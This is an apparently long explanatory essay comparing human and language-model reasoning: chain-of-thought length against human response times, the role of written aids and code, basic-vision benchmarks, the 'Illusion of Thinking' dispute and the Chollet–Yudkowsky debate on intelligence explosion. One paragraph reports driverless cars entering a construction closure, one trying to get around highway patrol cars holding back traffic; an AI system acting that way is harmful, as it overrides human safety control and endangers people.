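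A three-minute horizon also means that a pass through the layers can do more than a human glance. Few adults could instantly solve a problem that takes them three minutes with a calculator. Like people, models need written steps for long problems, but they can solve much longer problems without them than people can.

### Written steps and human response times

If writing out steps does for models what slow thinking does for people, the problems that people think about longest should also lead models to write the longest chains of reasoning. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested this in 2025 with reasoning models, which learn to write long chains before replying because engineers reward them for right answers. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people on seven kinds of problem but counted tokens for the models, since a model's speed depends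 on its hardware.

Among problems of the same kind, the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote had an average correlation of 0.57 with people's response times, so token counts account for about a third of the variation in those times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Across the averages for the seven kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because it is based on only seven points, and tasks that differ so much in length are easy to put in the same order.

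The match might mean only that models have learned which problems look hard. A model could write more for a syllogism containing "some are not" simply because such syllogisms came with long explanations in its training data. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, therefore used problems without such signs. Each problem described two events and asked which of two explanations fitted them better. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the second is better.

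The study had 120 participants and 160 problems. Longer problems take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people's response times with the number of tokens the models wrote. The remaining correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, and all were statistically significant. This means that token counts accounted for between 5% and 30% of the variation in response times. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20 when told to think step by step. That was not significantly different from the correlation for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, so the training may matter less than writing the reasoning down.

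People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% on those it failed. Arthur sees this as a sign that the models reason about the problems instead of recalling answers. But 47.8% is below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests that some of the official answers are doubtful. If so, people and models may have shared a reasonable opinion rather than a weakness.

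Three letters in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where de Varda and colleagues had published, objected to the comparison. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, summarise the exchange:

| Critic | Objection | Reply by de Varda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dujmović | Two systems can behave alike and work by different mechanisms, as a bird and a car might | The match in effort is a fact that needs explaining, and they claim no shared mechanism |
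| Y. Hu | The written steps may influence later text without representing the actual computation | Steps can measure effort without being an accurate report, as with people's descriptions of their own thinking |
| Vankov and others | Changing the length of the chain barely changes accuracy | Chains are linked to accuracy and reflect what makes problems complex |

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) support the last objection with an experiment. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, they ran GPT-OSS-120B without its chain of thought and at higher and lower settings for reasoning effort. Accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, though people take longer on the latter. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models write more on hard problems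 because their training data paired hard problems with long demonstrations.

Removing the chain is the most informative part of this experiment. If the model could solve the problems in one pass, the length of its chain can't reflect how much computation they required. This is a serious problem for treating chain length as a measure of necessary work. It is weaker evidence against the claim that long problems need written steps, because most of de Varda's problems were short.

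Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting affects how closely the models match people. They gave six of the same tasks to two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort, and the correlations with human response times were almost identical at all three. However, the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, particularly on arithmetic, and it appears to act as an upper limit on the length of the chain. The experiment therefore does not show whether the match would hold if the models wrote substantially more or less.

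Hu and Wang's closer look at arithmetic is more useful, with 168 problems where Vankov and colleagues had compared 12 addition problems. They checked whether the models wrote more when a problem had more digits, more numbers, a carry, or subtraction instead of addition. The models did in 47 of 48 comparisons, although not every difference was significant. A carry clearly slowed people down when the problems were in figures but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. Hu and Wang also cite a result on smaller models trained to imitate the chains of reasoning models. The imitators wrote long chains too, but their average correlation with people was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied, so copying long demonstrations does not fully explain the correlation.

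The length of a chain of thought is in general an unreliable measure of a problem's difficulty. *Performative Thinking?*, a study of small transformers trained from scratch, calls the connection between length and difficulty "brittle".

### Models that draw

Some models can edit an image, for example by drawing on it, while they work on a problem, and then take the changed image as input. In principle, this gives them a layout where the next step is easy to recognise, as the magic square does for a player in the number game. If a model draws a line between two points, it can detect what the line crosses instead of working it out from positions.

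*Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* cites evidence that neural networks' spatial reasoning improves substantially when they can take simple actions, such as drawing lines and boxes on images. The networks it tested only took in images, and it suggests this might explain why they didn't fully match how people perceive shapes. People can draw a shape, or imagine drawing it, which may affect how complex it looks to them.

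There is much less evidence about drawing than about written steps. An improvement after drawing could come from the new picture or from the additional computation needed to produce it. Researchers could separate the two by letting a model draw and then replacing its drawing with the original image, as *Ceiling of a Task* erased the written chain. If accuracy dropped to the level without drawing, the improvement would have come from the picture.

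Choosing a helpful layout for written reasoning is a further ability. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reports an analysis of more than 170,000 reasoning chains from open models, which found that the models relied on simple default strategies when tasks got harder. A person stuck on a list of numbers may try arranging them in a square, but a model that only extends its list would miss the advantage of that layout.

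### How a model's text differs from a person's paper

A model can consult its chain of thought more easily than a person can consult notes on paper. Attention gives every new token access to all the text so far, as long as it fits within the model's limit. A human reader sees only a few letters clearly at a time and has to search for the rest. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* shows how much this difference matters when comparing people with models. People did reasonably well on tricky sentences when they could look back and forth between the sentence and the question. When the experimenters made rereading harder, people's accuracy fell below that of a range of models, which always had the sentence available.

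The difference is extreme in tests of memory. Centaur, a language model adapted to predict human behaviour, repeated 256 digits perfectly, according to Vankov and colleagues. That is more than three times as many as S.F. managed after long practice. The human limit of four chunks has no close equivalent for text that a model can still attend to.

Language models can also reason without words. Arthur cites 2024 work in which Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a model to feed the numbers from its last layer back in as the next input, instead of first converting them into a token. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves something similar for models that run the same layers repeatedly. If the number of repetitions grows even slowly with the length of the input, the model can follow paths through directed graphs that a model with a fixed number of layers probably can't. A transformer needs to use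 its own results as new input for long calculations, and writing them down is only one way to do that.

Other experiments, also cited by Arthur, found that meaningless filler tokens can replace a chain of thought on some tasks, whereas in *Ceiling of a Task* filler brought accuracy down to the ceiling. These results may be compatible, because filler gives a model more room to compute in parallel but no intermediate results to build on. It could therefore help with tasks that split into independent parts but not with the five cups.

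Results from language models therefore support a weaker form of the symbol view, in which intermediate results must be fed back as input but don't have to be words or marks. This fits the cases of S.A. and G.S., patients who reasoned well after losing most of their language. De Varda draws a similar conclusion from the models' own text, which often contains mistakes or nonsense before a right answer, and suggests in the MIT News article that the computation probably takes place in an abstract form that is not language.

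### What the likeness shows about brains

The formal limits do not apply to brains, because they assume that the input passes through a stack of layers only once. The brain's neurons feed back to one another, so a signal can go round many times before a person speaks or writes. The Necker cube network of Rumelhart and colleagues worked this way too, updating its state repeatedly until it settled. A brain could therefore do long serial calculations internally if it could keep the interim results accurate. People struggle to multiply 347 by 286 in their heads because they forget digits.

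Writing steps down makes up for different limitations in people and language models. Paper gives people a more reliable memory, and sometimes a better layout, for steps their brains could take anyway. Written tokens give a model more rounds of computation as well as a place to keep results. Both do better with written steps, but that is not evidence that they do so for the same reason.

Similar errors and response times can also come from different mechanisms, as Dujmović objected. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found that people and models make similar mistakes in everyday reasoning, and they argue that both rely on matching patterns. This is a good reply to anyone who cites such mistakes as proof that models don't reason, because the same mistakes would then show that people don't reason either. It is weaker evidence that people and models match patterns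 in the same way, since the problems themselves can cause similar mistakes.

*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025) used brain recordings to compare 25 people with eight open models on abstract patterns, and found some similarity between the models' internal representations and people's. This similarity shows that the two systems group problems in related ways, but not which steps lead from the representation to the answer. Finding that out would require experiments that alter a step in each system.

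Language models show that fast recognition, applied repeatedly to its own output, can produce long and correct reasoning without a separate reasoning system. Frankish's critics can no longer say that such an arrangement could not work. But the models learned from a huge amount of reasoning that people wrote down, so they do little to explain how people learned to reason before there was anything to read.

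## How people and machines compare once their aids are counted

In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked what makes people smarter than machines. They wrote that people are far better at seeing objects in natural scenes, understanding language, retrieving memories that suit the situation, making plans, and learning to do all this more fluently with practice. They did not think people were quicker or more precise.

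McClelland and colleagues explained this by arguing that everyday tasks require people to weigh many weak clues at once. A reader can often make out three smudged letters, none of them legible alone, because only one combination makes a word. Extra clues slow down a computer that checks them one at a time, but they make people faster. The researchers concluded that machines needed networks of simple units working at the same time, and that better programs alone would not be enough.

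Two years later, in *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that it is comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or pass intelligence tests like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes his evolutionary explanation, that perception and movement draw on a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and only "the thinnest veneer of human thought". In his view, abstract thought seems hard to people because they have had so little time to get good at it.

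Both accounts predicted that people would stay ahead of machines in perception, but they differed on reasoning. One treats abstract thought as a thin and recent skill, which machines could master without perceiving well, while the other, held by the 1986 research group, treats reasoning as repeated recognition, so machines would have to become good at recognition first.

### Mathematics, long tasks and driving

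Machines now do very well at mathematics. In July 2026, AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants did too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

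Olympiad problems have known solutions, but on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 unsolved mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs.

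Machines can also work for much longer than they could recently. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The longest has grown from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours. Models do worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that engineers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but not when success is a matter of opinion.

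Driving requires perception and movement, skills Moravec thought would be hardest for machines. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) describes Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In the same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The cars also have laser scanners, radar and detailed maps, so their safety record does not show that they see as well as people do.

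The order in which machines gained these abilities favours the 1986 account. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that the reasoning programs Moravec admired, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, worked only in closed settings with fixed rules. Machines became good at recognising objects around 2012. Only later did they reason well about open-ended problems, using networks of the general kind that McClelland and colleagues had recommended. But those networks are still poor at visual perception, which Moravec's account predicts better.

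### Tests of basic vision

Several tests from 2026 use picture questions that most people find easy. *BabyVision* (2026) covers skills that children develop before they can speak. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, introduced ActiveVision, in which people and models have to look at a picture repeatedly, for example to follow a rope through its crossings or count separate fields in an aerial photograph. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can combine local cues into a whole. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 short-answer questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly.

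| Test | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| *BabyVision*, January | 94.1% | 49.7% |
| ActiveVision, July | 96.1% | 10.6% |
| *GestaltBench*, November, same 60 items for both | 66.7% | 30.0% |
| HumanSightBench, November | 100%, by design | 65.6% |

The human samples are very small, with three people for ActiveVision and two for the 60 items from *GestaltBench*. The HumanSightBench figure overstates the models' performance, because Su and colleagues counted a question as solved if a model got it right in any of three attempts. Even so, no model solved more than 27.5% of the questions that required counting.

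On ActiveVision, the models undercounted more as the number of objects grew, and when they had to follow a path they usually went wrong within the first two steps. Zhang and colleagues think the models take in the picture once and cannot reliably return to it, whereas people keep moving their eyes to check what they think they have seen. Longer written reasoning hardly helped. Moving GPT-5.5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting improved its score from 2.4% to 10.6% and cost nearly a hundred times as much per question. This fits the 1986 group's belief that reasoning is repeated recognition, since extra steps cannot make up for details a model failed to recognise.

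Part of the gap, however, comes from how test makers choose questions. Su and colleagues kept only questions that people find easy, then removed those that models had also mastered. Someone could just as well collect sums that are easy for computers and impossible for people. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* makes this objection to the paradox in general. Countless tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and countless others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers mostly discuss tasks on which people and machines differ, so difficulty for people and difficulty for machines look like opposites.

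Another part of the gap comes from how images are given to the model. *ResVision* (2026) changed how images are resized and how a model inspects parts of them. Averaged over four models, accuracy on BabyVision's 388 questions rose from about 44% to about 72%. The improvement was largest for fine detail and smallest for following a line. Some of the models' failures seem to come from poor input, much as a person may misread an eye chart only because they need glasses.

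Models can also beat people at detecting AI-generated portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models with 1,667 adults on this task. In June 2026 no model did better than adults in their twenties and thirties, but a month later the best models did. People's confidence was still a better guide than the models' confidence to whether an answer was right.

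### What each side may use

Olympiad contestants have nine hours over two days, with pen and paper but no calculator. A model that writes out its reasoning has something like paper, so the Olympiad is one of the fairer comparisons. Many other comparisons give people and models different aids. For instance, Ward and colleagues tested models without written steps, but based the models' time horizons on how long people take with a calculator, pencil and paper.

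Writing programs is a much more powerful aid than writing notes. Zhang and colleagues gave models the ActiveVision questions again and let them write and run code to analyse the pictures.

| | Without code | With code | Time per question with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | 14.7 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | 12.5 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | 13.9 minutes |
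| People | 96.1% | – | – |

People took about 34 seconds per question and used only their eyes. Code helped models most when a question could be reduced to a measurement, such as comparing two outlines, and much less when they had to follow a path. In one maze, a program treated a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a route through it. The model looked at the drawing and accepted it, although Zhang and colleagues think a glance would have exposed the mistake. Code therefore has the same limitation as a diagram, because its user must be able to read the result.

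Some researchers block this kind of help to measure what a model can see on its own. In Tang, Xu and colleagues' *MarrBench* (2026), the model writes a program that draws its answer, such as the outline of every object in a photograph, but the program cannot access the photograph. The best of ten models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 65.2 out of 100. All ten did better on the coarse features of a scene than on its exact outlines.

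The clearest evidence that aids change the result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and that it scored 99.9% when it also kept its earlier reasoning. At its low reasoning setting the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, so keeping the reasoning made far more difference than thinking longer. With its reasoning kept, the model at its highest setting needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

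ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, who had no notepad and no way to run code. People playing a game remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so their situation was probably closer to the version in which the model kept its reasoning, although the model's record was more exact than their memory. A third version let the model write its own programs, and ARC Prize rightly treats it as a test of the model and its tools together.

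In its notes, the model invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2` for a planned sequence of changes. Rumelhart and colleagues ranked this kind of invention very high among human abilities. They said people do it by adapting older systems, and the model did the same with algebra and programming.

The comparison depends on the choice of people as well as the choice of aids. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task lengths with skilled professionals who average about five years' relevant experience. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons and found that differences between individuals could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the trend is much more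 reliable than any single horizon.

Work inside a company may also be messier than the test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This criticism applies mainly to people who use the trend to forecast what AI will do in ordinary jobs.

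### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper Apple released in June 2025, started an argument about aids that still influences how people interpret such tests. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the shortest solution for *n* discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move and could not run code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five discs, which take 31 moves, but began to fail at about eight, which take 255.

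Shojaee and colleagues described this as a collapse of reasoning, and had three further reasons for thinking that the models were not just running out of room. The models wrote less as they approached the point of failure. Giving them the solution procedure did not help, although following a procedure should be much easier than discovering one. And Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before the fiftieth move with twelve.

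*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test had measured how much text a model can write. Models of the same period were very accurate when asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and they used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The reply also objected that a long solution is not necessarily difficult. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas a shorter puzzle may require searching many options at every step.

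Some arithmetic shows which parts of the reply are sound. The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens. The last column of the table assumes that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and that its mistakes are independent.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens available per move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2,065 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 251 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 63 | 36% |
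| 12 | 4,095 | 16 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 2 | Practically zero |

Two tokens per move is too few to write out the 15-disc solution, because each move has to name a disc and two pegs. But the models had plenty of room at eight discs, so the length limit does not explain why they failed there. Small, independent slips explain more. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would finish eight discs without a mistake only about 8% of the time. This would look like a sudden collapse, even if the model knew the procedure. Independent slips do not explain why Claude failed earlier with twelve discs than with ten.

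A similar objection applies more strongly to another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for the larger puzzles, which made those with six or more pairs impossible to solve. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both experiments. Models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it in stages.

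The models did struggle to carry out long procedures by hand, but so do people. In Fansher and colleagues' experiments, 45% of people failed to finish the five-disc puzzle in their heads, even though they could look up the position when they got lost. Nobody concluded that these people could not reason. A person who had to produce 32,767 moves would write a program too. Tests should forbid code if they are meant to measure how reliably a model follows a procedure, but probably not if they are meant to measure whether it understands the puzzle.

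### Whether a person with paper can do anything a machine can

In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing observed that a person with paper, pencil and rubber who follows instructions strictly is in effect a universal machine. Such a machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, if it has the instructions and enough time and storage. A person working this way could therefore, in principle, compute anything that even the most advanced computer can.

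In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be understood, because they can keep creating new explanations and can use computers to add to their speed and memory. On this view, a faster artificial or alien mind would reach ideas sooner, but it could not have an idea that people are in principle unable to grasp.

The usual reply is that a comparison made "in principle" leaves out practical limits. A clerk who carried out one elementary operation per second without sleeping would need about 317 years for a calculation of ten billion operations, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds. If the clerk made one mistake in every thousand operations, the result would contain ten million mistakes. Doing every step twice and comparing the results would catch nearly all of them but double the time. Reading is also limited,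 since at the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, a person awake 16 hours a day would read about two gigabytes in 80 years.

Deutsch can accept all this, because a person may use a computer to do the calculating. A more serious problem is that a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. Similarly, a clerk with enough centuries could work through every operation of a language model by hand and write down a correct proof without understanding it. To reach his conclusion from Turing's observation, Deutsch also needs the claim that any explanation can be broken into steps that a person can grasp and put back together.

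That claim is plausible for mathematics, where a proof consists of small steps by definition. It is less reassuring if a proof has too many steps for anyone to read. A mathematician can trust a computer-checked proof without following it. If machines produce such proofs faster than people can study them, people will know that many things are true without knowing why, even if they could understand any one of the proofs.

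### Whether intelligence lies mostly in shared tools

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC tests, drew the opposite lesson from people's dependence on aids. *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) argues against the idea that a machine slightly better than people at designing AI would start a rapid chain in which each machine designs a better one. Chollet held that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, instruments and institutions that took many generations to build. On this view, a child who grew up without them would not get far, and people with exceptionally high intelligence test scores rarely achieve anything extraordinary. A single clever machine would depend on the same surroundings, and could not improve itself much faster than they improved.

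Chollet added that civilisation already improves itself, since better tools help people make better tools, but this has not led to runaway improvement. Science has far more people and much better equipment than it did a century ago, but in his view it advances at a fairly steady pace, because each discovery makes the next one harder and researchers spend more time keeping up with each other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligent AI, published a reply the same year. He argued that the brain must account for an enormous difference, since chimpanzees can live in the same surroundings as people and do not learn physics. Human brains also built civilisation with no older civilisation to help them. Tools multiply what a mind can do, but a better mind gets more out of the same tools, and a machine could read the same books as people. Yudkowsky had also written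 that autumn about AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of accumulated human Go play after a few days of playing against itself.

Chollet argues more convincingly about where ability comes from, and Yudkowsky about whether one machine can acquire it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. The general models that came later learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Chollet's view. But a single model now holds much of that material, and a company can run thousands of copies of it, which no individual person can match. Those copies also use shared tools, such as search engines and programming languages, at least as well as people do.

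GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is also relevant because Chollet's group designed the games to require very little cultural knowledge. ARC Prize considers the result a step towards general ability but not proof that the model has reached it, since the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals.

Evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development is still limited. Newsroom America reports that, according to METR, AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both very unsure how to interpret the evidence they had seen. Even a reliable doubling would be consistent with both Chollet's view and Yudkowsky's. Chollet could say that other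 bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to run experiments, will hold the rate at about that level. On Yudkowsky's view, the rate should keep rising as better models do more of the work. Repeating the same assessment every few months would help show whether it does.

### What people add to a joint team

If intelligence lies partly in tools, a person with an AI system should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of those without it. But when experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations.

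The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that the result in that analysis depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the two working together beat either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54.

A person who overrules a more accurate AI can make the results worse. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, and the person overrules the AI on one question in five. If the person cannot tell when the AI is likely to be wrong, the team will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of the time. To improve on 90%, the person has to overrule the AI mainly when it is wrong, which is difficult for someone who knows less about the problem. For the same reason, a person may accept a bad answer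 too readily. The Turkish pupils who practised with GPT Base could not tell which of its answers to trust, or did not try.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work than when they did not. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers. Both findings compare different experiments, whose results varied greatly, so other differences between the experiments may explain them. But dividing the work makes sense if people and AI are good at different things. ActiveVision suggests that a model could write the program while a person glances at the drawing to see whether the route goes through a hedge. METR's results suggest that people could decide which experiments or evaluations are worth doing. With the October mathematics, people chose the problems and the model did most of the rest.

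What people can usefully add to an AI's work will change as models improve. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in them are out of date. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons come from experiments that also tested the AI on its own. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI alone.
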